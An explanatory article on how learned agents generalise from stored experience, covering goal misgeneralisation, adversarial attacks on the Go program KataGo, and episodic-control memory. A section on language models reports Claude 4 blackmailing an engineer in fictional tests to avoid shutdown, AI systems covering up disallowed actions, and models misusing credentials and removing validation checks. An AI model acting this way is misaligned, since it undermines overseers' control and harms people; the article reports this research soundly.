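# How learned agents use stored experience in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations

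## What a learned agent brings to a situation it has not met

A learned agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them, and that learned from data how to choose them. Examples include game-playing programs, driverless cars and language models that operate a computer. In a new situation, such an agent has only what it observes at that moment and what it kept from earlier experience, either in the numbers inside its neural network or in notes it can look up. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), robotics and the newer field of language-model agents all study how well that experience serves in a new situation when mistakes are costly and time is short. They often use different words for the same thing, so the vocabulary comes first.

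### A closed ramp

Suppose a driverless car approaches a freeway ramp at night at 60 miles an hour. A sign marks the ramp as closed, and a row of widely spaced cones runs across it, with one gap wide enough for a car. The software has handled many cones and ramps, but never this layout. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes similar cases in which Waymo robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs and between cones into freeway work zones that spring.

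The *state* is the whole situation at one instant, including the positions and speeds of the car, the cones and the other traffic, and whether a crew is at work past the bend. The car's sensors provide only an *observation*, a partial and noisy view of the state that may not include the crew. An *action* is what the agent does next, here some mix of steering and braking. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. After each action the state changes and the agent observes again, until the *episode* (here, one trip) ends. A *trajectory* is the record of an episode, including its observations, actions and outcome.

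During training, the agent also receives a number at each step, the *reward*, which might be small and positive for progress and large and negative for a collision. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode, though most formulas give later rewards less weight. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86 now. The *value* of a state is the average return a policy would collect from there.

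The return at the ramp becomes known only after the car has braked or driven through. When choosing, the agent has at best an estimate of each option's value, or expected return, based on other ramps.

The same terms apply to a language model that repairs code or books travel. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) defines such an agent as a policy that maps the history of the interaction to the next action, which can be a thought, a plan or a tool call. The software around the model, its *harness*, feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

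### Where experience sits

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the memory of language models into three stores, and this division also applies to the car.

The *weights* are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The network uses them for every action, so it never has to look up what they hold. Changing them is slow. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company flags poor driving in its records, generates better alternatives as training data, tests the result in simulation and releases the new version only after a safety review. A ramp that one car misjudges tonight is therefore unlikely to change any car's policy tomorrow. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) adds that retraining is expensive and can damage what the network learned before. Nor can anyone delete a single bad lesson from the weights. *Learning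 to Remember* (2026) says only that memory inside the model is efficient to use but less transparent and harder to edit safely.

The *context* is what the model is reading now. For a language model, this is its instructions and the steps of the task so far; for the car, it is roughly the most recent stretch of sensor data. New information in the context affects the model's behavior immediately but is lost when the session ends. Context windows have grown to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but Liang and colleagues note that filling them takes a lot of computation and that models tend to make little use of information in the middle.

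An *external memory* is a store outside the weights where an agent saves and retrieves records, such as notes, past trajectories, or a library of working code. The agent can add records quickly, they persist between sessions, and someone can correct or delete a single entry. The car's nearest equivalent is its detailed map, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes as another input, "acting as a mental memory". An operator could mark a ramp as closed on the map before the first car of the evening gets there.

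A record in external memory has no effect until it is retrieved, usually by a search for records that resemble the present situation, and copied into the agent's context. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "functional forgetting" for cases where a record is still stored but ranks too low for the search to return it. The problem gets worse as the memory grows, because stale and conflicting records accumulate alongside the good ones.

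| | Weights | Context | External memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the car | The driving network | Recent sensor data | The map |
| In a language-model agent | The trained model | The text it is reading | Notes, trajectories, saved skills |
| Adding new experience | Slow: retrain, then test | Immediate | Quick |
| How long it lasts | Until later training overwrites it | Until the session ends | Until someone deletes it |
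| Condition for use | None | It must fit, and get the model's attention | Retrieval must find it |
| Correcting one item | Hard | Easy, for this session | Easy |

The boundaries between these stores are less clear than a table suggests. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* counts a fourth store, the internal activations that a model computes as it processes text. These form as quickly as context, but people can hardly inspect or edit them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents will still need external memory as contexts grow, because a longer context offers no storage across sessions, no selective search through months of history and no control over deletion.

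Designers disagree about whether an agent should store its experience mainly in its weights or in an external record. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) sets out the case for using weights in robots and other agents with bodies, which is that practised skill should be automatic and that weights stay the same size while a searchable record grows with every experience. The main argument for an external record is that looking things up has worked well in language tasks. For the car, the time it takes to look things up also matters.

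The trajectory from the night at the ramp can become training data, stay in the context for the rest of the trip, or go into a store as a record. An agent can also infer an *abstraction* from its trajectories, meaning a rule or skill such as "a row of cones across a ramp closes the ramp, whatever the gaps". The rule applies to more ramps than the record does, but it leaves out the details that would show where it stops applying.

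### Three ways for a situation to be new

Sometimes every part of a situation is familiar and only the combination is new. A driving policy may have encountered cones, ramps, rain and darkness in training, but never all together. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this combinatorial interpolation. How hard it is depends on the training data. If cones only ever appeared in daylight and at low speed, the policy had no opportunity to learn that cones, light and speed vary independently, and it may have learned them as a single pattern.

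A situation can also look familiar when its rules have changed. In *NovGrid* (2022), a test environment made of simple grid worlds, a door that used to open with one key now requires two. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives a subtler example using CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes four numbers, which are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. It does not observe gravity, the length of the pole or the force of each push. If the force changes, the first observation can look the same as before, and the agent can detect the change only from what happens after its first push. In the freeway example, the equivalent would be a gap in the cones that leads to an open lane on most nights but tonight is the entrance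 for construction trucks.

Finally, a situation can look unfamiliar. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead, where the right decision is to turn around or take another route even though the lanes beside it may be clear. An unfamiliar appearance may not matter, though. Kirk and colleagues mention a block-stacking robot that encounters a block in a new colour, which has no bearing on how the block stacks.

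How familiar a scene looks is a poor guide to whether old experience still applies to it. A changed rule is probably the worst case, because the agent can't detect the change from its first observation. For this reason, Boult and colleagues measure dissimilarity, which is how far the present world differs from the worlds the agent has experienced, separately from regret, which is how much worse the agent's action turns out than the best available one.

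Whether a situation is new also depends on the agent. *NovelGym* (2024), another test environment, gives the example of a floor plan changed to its mirror image. This is new to an agent that navigates by an assumed layout, but may not be to one that steers by lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

### Training contexts, test contexts and the gap between them

To measure this, researchers need a formal way to describe an agent that is trained in one situation and used in another. They usually start with the Markov decision process, a model in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state, the action and chance. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) added a hidden setting that governs how the world behaves and stays fixed throughout. Their example was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location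 and device.

Kirk and colleagues build on a later version of the idea, in which the setting, which they call a context, stays fixed within an episode but can change between episodes. In a video game, the context is the level. For a car, it includes the city, the weather, the time of day, the road surface and the destination. "Training context" and "test context" always mean versions of the environment, not the text a language model is reading. A contextual Markov decision process is the whole collection of versions, together with the probability of drawing each one.

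The designer picks a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. Write R(π, C) for the mean return of policy π over the contexts in C. The generalisation gap is

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

The standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, is to train a policy on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range of levels the generator can produce. A policy that averaged 90 points on the training levels and 60 on the full range would have a generalization gap of 30 points.

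A small gap is easy to misread, because a policy that acts at random scores equally badly everywhere and so has a gap of about zero. Easy test contexts can also shrink the gap or turn it negative. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, for instance when a user cares more about avoiding a nasty surprise than about the highest expected score. The closed ramp raises another problem, because both terms of the gap are means, and one disastrous context in ten thousand may barely change a mean.

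It also matters where the test contexts come from. If the same generator produced the training and test sets, the test levels are new but of a familiar kind. If the policy trained in a simulator and now drives on a road, or trained in Phoenix and now drives in a snowy city, it faces *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations it trained on and those it now meets. The formalism does not guarantee that the training contexts are informative about the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to design collections of contexts where generalisation is impossible without strong outside knowledge of the new ones. Anyone who expects an agent to cope is assuming that the two sets share something.

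### Costly errors, short time and uncertainty

A situation is *high-stakes* when it allows a serious error that nobody can undo. This definition follows *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), which uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to the crash of a robotic vehicle. The risk of such harm rules out trial and error, which is how most learning algorithms with formal guarantees work. They try more or less everything and keep what does well. That is acceptable if actions have no lasting effect, or if the agent starts afresh after each episode, as it can in a simulator but not on a freeway.

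An ordinary learner adds up its payoffs, so many good steps can make up for a terrible one. Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the payoffs. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without a catastrophe.

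An agent that cannot experiment has to rely on similar cases. Plaut and colleagues state the underlying assumption that when an agent takes the action a mentor has shown to be right in one situation and uses it in another, the resulting loss of safety is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. The door with two keys shows how this assumption can fail. The distance between the old door and the new one is zero if judged by looks, but the old action no longer works. The assumption may still hold under a richer description that includes how many keys the door takes, but an agent that compares situations only by their looks does not use that description.

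*Time pressure* means that the surroundings keep changing while the agent decides. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers about 27 metres every second. Waymo uses models that combine vision and language to interpret odd scenes, but has found them too slow for real-time control, so a faster component handles immediate reactions. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car: "Milliseconds really matter." A language model that edits a document is usually under no such pressure, because the document stays the same while the model decides.

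Uncertainty comes in two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much data the agent has, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data and goes away with more knowledge. Suppose that the car loses 200 points of reward for taking a detour, a million for hitting a work crew, and none for driving through the gap safely. Driving through is then the better choice only if the risk of hitting the crew is below 1 in 5,000. The car cannot distinguish a risk of that size from no risk after only a few hundred uneventful passes through similar gaps, so its uncertainty is largely epistemic.

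Whether uncertainty counts as chance or missing information depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the result of a toss better than chance, even though a coin toss is the standard example of pure chance. Similarly, whether the truck ahead will slow down is chance to a policy that ignores brake lights, but missing information to one that could read them.

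More data does not always help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes ignorance that more samples of the same kind would remove from ignorance that only data from elsewhere can remove. For example, a fleet that drives only on open ramps could drive another million miles on them without learning anything about closed ones.

An agent may report its uncertainty as a single number, called its confidence. *Calibration* is the agreement between that number and the actual rate of success, so when an agent reports 90%, it should succeed nine times in ten. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) ties the confidence of an agent that acts in many steps to the outcome of the whole episode, since the decision to trust the agent, stop it or hand over to a person depends on where the episode is heading. Calibration is a property of a collection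 of cases, so it is a weak guide to any single one. An agent that succeeds on 90% of all ramps and reports 90% at every ramp is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish the closed ramp from the open ones.

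## Training behaviour that holds outside the training conditions

### What the weights do with a new input

When an agent acts from its weights, its network takes in an observation as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them layer by layer using fixed weights, and outputs a score for each possible action. No step checks whether the observation resembles the training data, so the network produces an action for a ramp layout that never appeared in training just as it does for one that appeared a thousand times.

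A policy's action depends on which features its weights rely on. Suppose a simple driving policy computes a score for braking, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and brakes when the score is above 0.5. Here x₁ is 1 if cones cross the ramp, and x₂ is 1 if a sign marks the ramp as closed; otherwise each is 0. If every closed ramp in the training data had both cones and a sign, and every open ramp had neither, then any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. But if the car meets a ramp with cones but no sign, weights of 1 and 0 give a score of 1 and the car brakes, while weights of 0 and 1 give a score of 0 and it drives through. Adding more ramps like those in the training data would not favour either pair of weights.

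Real networks have millions of weights or more, so they have many such ties. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of the weights can score equally well on the training data but differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that its design and training method favour, and on chance, such as its random starting weights. The developer can't tell from the training score which one it produced.

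### CoinRun and Procgen

For years, researchers commonly tested game-playing agents on the same levels they had trained them on, which hid this problem. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to expose it. In each program-generated level, the character starts at the far left and gets a reward only for reaching a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, with the same total amount of play for each set, and then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the share of new levels solved and the generalisation gap in percentage points, for a small network and a deeper one.

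| Training levels | Small network: new levels solved | Gap | Deeper network: new levels solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 32.7 | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 70.5% | 27.3 | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 23.2 | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 11.8 | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 1.7 | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 0.8 | 98.3% | −0.2 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved more than 99% of those levels and about two-thirds of the new ones, apparently because they had memorised much of the small training set. As the set grew, the gap between the small network's two scores narrowed, but partly because its score on the training levels fell by ten points. The deeper network's training score barely fell.

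The number of levels needed varies a lot with the task. In a maze game from the same study, where the agent saw only the squares around it and had to remember the rest, the gap was still nearly 12 points with 16,000 mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels before they performed as well on new levels as on the training levels. Another experiment imitated the older way of training, in which an agent plays a fixed sequence of levels and moves on when it completes one. The agents became competent at the early levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game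 in general.

Training on more levels worked well in these tests, but all the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones. In CoinRun, that generator always put the coin in the same place.

### When the skill carries over and the goal does not

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with the coin in its usual place, next to the wall at the right-hand end of every level. They then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the wall.

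The agent was rewarded correctly throughout training, only for touching the coin. But in those levels, heading for the coin and heading right led to the same path and the same return, so the reward could not favour either. Heading right is apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent still acts capably in the new environment, but as if it were maximising a different reward from the one it trained on. This requires training varied enough to teach a robust skill, and a stand-in for the goal that is correlated with the reward in training but not later. Both conditions are easy to meet outside games too.

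Training on many levels did not prevent the failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, used 100,000 levels, far more than the deeper network in the table needed. Its agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, which often lies on the way. It plausibly did slightly better because it was better at dodging.

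Like many reinforcement-learning agents, this one had an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of the current state, which training uses to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and that whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. When they made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The same reward signal had thus produced one wrong goal in the actor and a different one in the critic, so a developer who inspected the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

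An agent can fail by losing its skill or by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, and in a high-stakes setting the second failure is usually worse. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did not do much, so it caused little harm. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully and kept doing so even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting. Similarly, a car that steers neatly through the gap in the cones may reach the work crew, which is much worse than stalling in front of the cones.

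The right kind of variation in training helps, and sometimes a little is enough. When Langosco and colleagues retrained the CoinRun agent with the coin at a random spot in just 2% of the levels, its behaviour improved greatly, and more randomisation improved it further. Shah and colleagues found much the same in a small grid game, where an agent gains points for apples, loses them when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had also practised without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, the length used in the test.

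The problem was harder to fix in mazes. An agent trained with its cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training did not fix this, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed in training therefore differs between tasks, so there is no general percentage to recommend.

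The variation also has to separate the goal from the stand-in, so the developer has to have thought of the stand-in. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training did not show whether the goal was the colour or the shape, and a developer who cared about lines might never have thought to vary the colour.

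### Opponents that search for the weak spot

In the board game Go, researchers have trained programs to find situations where a strong player's experience misleads it. Their main target has been KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It learned by playing against itself and picks each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

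*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack in which an adversary plays repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. The adversary can query KataGo's network but cannot see the weights. After training, it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, although amateur humans can beat the adversary. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo misjudges as safe, and then captures the group. Giving KataGo ten million visits per move did not reliably stop the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play the attack by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

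Amateur Go players can learn to defend against the trick fairly easily, so a fix looked feasible. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three possible fixes in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

The most direct defence was to practise the positions. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written ring positions, later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks handled the original adversary well. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against them. One won 91% of games at 512 visits against the strongest network of late 2023, using a quite different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Training this adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The developer added positions from the newer attacks to the practice games, but another adversary, which used a larger ring,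 won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

In another experiment, KataGo and an adversary took turns to improve for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But a newly trained adversary beat it in 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits of search per move, and training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used for the defence. At 4,096 visits the new adversary won only 4% of games, so extra search offers some protection if the player has time for it. It was less effective against the last adversary from the nine rounds, which still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

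The remaining hypothesis was that KataGo was vulnerable because of its type of network, which combines information from small patches of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program on a different design, a vision transformer, and a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They now suspect that the weakness comes from training only on self-play, since an opponent that plays the same way rarely produces unexpected positions.

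The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024. Defending against any one known attack is easy, but none of the defences held against a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. These variations look minor to a human, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over smoothly to the next. Tseng and colleagues propose faster ways of finding attacks, training against a whole population of opponents, and programs that keep learning while someone probes them.

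The difference between the coin and KataGo results is more likely to come from the tests than from the amount of relevant training data. The experimenters placed the coins at random, while the Go adversaries searched for whatever weakness was left. Moved coins did make up 2% of training, compared with a few tenths of a percent for ring positions, but a larger share did not remove the weaknesses in the arms race, where 18% of the defender's training games were against an adversary.

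The Go results probably overstate the danger for a robotaxi, because most agents have no opponent who trains against a private copy of them. But the results do show that a program can be far better than any human on average and still misjudge a shape that a beginner can learn to read, and that its ordinary win rate would not reveal the weakness.

### Language models

Language models also pick up accidental cues. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of simple sums with exactly two unknown values. In each example, the computer requested the values and then gave the answer. Gopher could also handle sums with one or three unknowns. When a sum had none, it produced redundant questions such as "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known. Every example had contained a question before the answer,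 and Gopher reproduced that pattern.

Those examples were in the model's context. To change a finished model's weights, developers mostly use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, and a score makes similar ones more or less likely in future. Either method could generalise better to new situations. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the situations that its own mistakes lead to, which examples written by someone else may never include. Supervised fine-tuning can use examples that explain why a choice is right, which a score cannot do.

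The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The content of the training data seems to have mattered more in this case than the training method. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to fix a failure in Claude 4. In fictional tests that gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trace the failure to a gap in the training contexts. Nearly all of the model's training in avoiding harm had consisted of chats with a user, but in the tests it acted on its own with software tools. In this unfamiliar setting, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about rogue machines.

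Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When they kept the same kind of dilemma but used responses in which the assistant also reasoned openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, even though the actions were equally good in both sets. Using nearly three times as much of the second kind of data reduced the rate to about 1%.

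Training on about 3 million tokens of advice conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases. In these conversations, a user describes their own ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the model itself is never tempted and uses no tools. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate automated audit of its behaviour. Training on test-like cases had not reduced misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on those cases, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

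Kutasov and colleagues mention that they also used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, "with similar effects", but they give no matched figures to show whether it generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. They do show that changing the responses within supervised fine-tuning alone reduced the rate from 15% to 3%.

Results conflict on a related technique, sometimes called midtraining, in which developers train a model on documents about good behaviour before fine-tuning it. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act) and stories of well-behaved AIs, and the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents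 they were trained on beforehand. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misbehaving AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents, but that the effect tended to vanish after the model was trained in reasoning. On more realistic tests, whether the documents were about good or bad AIs made no substantial difference.

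The later training may explain some of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which encourages the same behaviour as the documents, whereas training in reasoning is not specifically designed to preserve what the documents taught. This is a guess, because the documents and models also differed.

In December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also said that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The results in *Teaching Claude Why* were real improvements on the tests and audits of the time, which covered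 a finite list of misdeeds and mostly involved small and mid-sized models.

### What a developer can change

*More varied contexts* have the broadest support. They closed the gap in CoinRun and Procgen, and moving the coin in a small share of levels worked where training on 100,000 ordinary levels had not. They also help language models. Kutasov and colleagues varied the instructions in ordinary chat exercises and added descriptions of tools that the exercises did not require. The model then improved slightly but significantly faster on the tests.

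It is hard to know what to vary. A developer who has not noticed that the coin is always on the right will generate another 100,000 levels with the coin on the right. When dangerous cases have to be found by search, finding them also takes a lot of computation. In the Go arms race, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. For language models, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum essay, proposes adding decisions that a model might face only later, such as whether to evade human control. It warns that this could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a system that can work out the truth.

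Developers can use *randomised simulation* to create varied training conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. They vary colours, lighting or physics at random, hoping that the real world will look to the agent like one more variation. This is especially useful for dangerous situations, because the agent can practise without anyone getting hurt.

In their CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues covered random patches of the screen with random colours, and agents trained this way on 500 levels did better on new ones. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped even more. Both tests used a single game, so they provide little evidence about moving an agent from a simulator to a road. A simulator also varies only what its builders put into it. Random colours would not have changed the coin's position, and random weather will not teach a car that the gap in the cones is the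 entrance for construction trucks tonight.

*Training on reasons* is the only one of these options that, in principle, doesn't require the developer to foresee the situation, since a reason can apply where no example does. It was also remarkably efficient in Anthropic's experiments, but it depends heavily on the quality of the explanations. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose from about 1% back to 19%. They say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work. The option is also limited to agents that learn from language, which excludes a policy that maps camera images straight to steering.

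Whatever developers choose, they have to keep some kinds of variation out of the training data so that they can test whether the behaviour carries over. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it hides misbehaviour without removing much of it. OpenAI now uses a method similar to the Go attacks, described in *How we measure alignment*. Auditor agents alter a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job and removing validation checks that blocked it.

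## Retrieving stored cases by similarity

An external memory lets an agent use a single remarkable episode as soon as it meets a similar situation, without retraining. The agent bases its action on how the closest stored cases turned out, so the designer has to decide what counts as close and what the agent should do when no stored case is close enough.

### Episodic control

The idea came to reinforcement learning from the study of the brain. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan asked why an animal would act on its memory of single events when it could use statistics from many. Neuroscientists had already described two systems for choosing actions. A planning system, associated with the prefrontal cortex, searches through possible sequences of actions. A habit system, associated with the striatum, keeps a running estimate of each action's value, which is quick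 to use but slow to learn.

Lengyel and Dayan proposed a third system, *episodic control*, which relies on the hippocampus, a region that stores memories of events. When the agent gets a larger reward than it expected, it stores the sequence of states and actions that led there. If it later reaches one of those states, it repeats the sequence. If it has stored several sequences for that state, it follows the one with the highest reward.

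Lengyel and Dayan simulated an episodic agent, which repeats action sequences that worked before, in small decision trees. They compared it with a planner whose calculations contained random errors to represent limited working memory. The episodic agent did better when both had little experience. A planner with little data estimates similar values for all its options, so a small error can change which one looks best, while repeating a successful sequence needs hardly any calculation. The episodic agent's advantage lasted longer in trees with more branches. But Lengyel and Dayan set the size of the planner's errors by hand, and the episodic agent barely improved with further experience.

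### Storing the best return

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the proposal into an algorithm for video games. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for each state s and action a that it has tried. When an episode ends, it works backwards through the steps and calculates the return R that followed each action. If the pair is new, the agent stores R. Otherwise it updates the entry:

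Q(s,a) ← max(Q(s,a), R)

The table therefore holds the best return that ever followed each action. In a familiar state, the agent takes the action with the highest entry. For an unseen state, it estimates each action's value by finding the k nearest stored states for that action and averaging their entries:

Q(s,a) ≈ [Q(s₁,a) + … + Q(sₖ,a)] / k

The distance is between short lists of numbers, each compressed from a screen image. One version used a fixed random formula to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another used a network trained to reconstruct images.

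Blundell and colleagues tested the agent on five Atari games and on three levels of Labyrinth, a 3D environment. In the Atari games, 10% to 60% of the situations were exact repeats, which suited a table. In Labyrinth, fewer than 0.1% were, so nearly every decision depended on the neighbours. The agent still learned quickly. On a level with apples to collect and lemons to avoid, it needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a score that took A3C, a leading network-based method of the time, over 40 million. It also led early in all five Atari games, but network-based methods eventually overtook it in two of them, and A3C overtook it on the simplest Labyrinth level.

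### How the max rule preserves luck

In all of these games, the same action in the same state always had the same result. When results vary by chance, the max rule causes trouble, because a stored value can rise but never fall.

In the closed-ramp example, the car loses 200 points by taking the detour, a million by hitting a work crew, and nothing by driving through safely. If the risk of hitting the crew is 1 in 1,000, driving through loses 1,000 points on average, five times as many as the detour. But after one safe pass, the table holds 0 for driving through and −200 for the detour, so the car drives through again. If it hits the crew this time, the update is max(0, −1,000,000) = 0, and the stored value doesn't change. The 0 from the safe pass stays in the table unless the agent runs out of room and deletes the entry.

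Blundell and colleagues warn that the max rule, which stores the best return, does not suit environments with chance outcomes, where it would make an agent strongly risk-seeking. They also tried storing the latest return, which did worse in preliminary experiments. That is weak evidence for the max rule, since their games had no unlucky outcomes for it to discard.

Brea (2017), in *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?*, simulated decision trees with chance outcomes and found that episodic control learned quickly but then got stuck on poor choices. It also did badly in a maze without chance outcomes, where a simple learner that updates its estimates step by step soon overtook it. The episodic agent could repeat a whole route but could not join the first half of one route to the second half of another.

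*Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2025) and *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) both still store the best return, although they use language models to represent the situations. An agent built this way would have the same bias towards lucky actions in tasks where chance affects the outcome.

### Weighting cases by distance

A plain average gives the nearest case no more influence than the k-th nearest. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, weighted each case by its distance instead. If dᵢ is the distance to case i and Qᵢ is its stored value, then

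kᵢ = 1 / (dᵢ² + δ)

Q = (k₁Q₁ + k₂Q₂ + …) / (k₁ + k₂ + …)

The small constant δ prevents division by zero when a match is exact. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the shares add up to 100%. Pritzel and colleagues used the 50 nearest cases and δ = 0.001.

The following example uses three cases and δ = 0.25. The stored returns are the same on both sides of the table, and only the distances differ.

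| Stored return | Near: d² | Weight | Share | Far: d² | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 65.9% | 100 | 0.00998 | 33.9% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 26.4% | 101 | 0.00988 | 33.5% |
| −20 | 4 | 0.24 | 7.8% | 104 | 0.00959 | 32.6% |
| **Total weight** | | **3.04** | | | **0.029** | |
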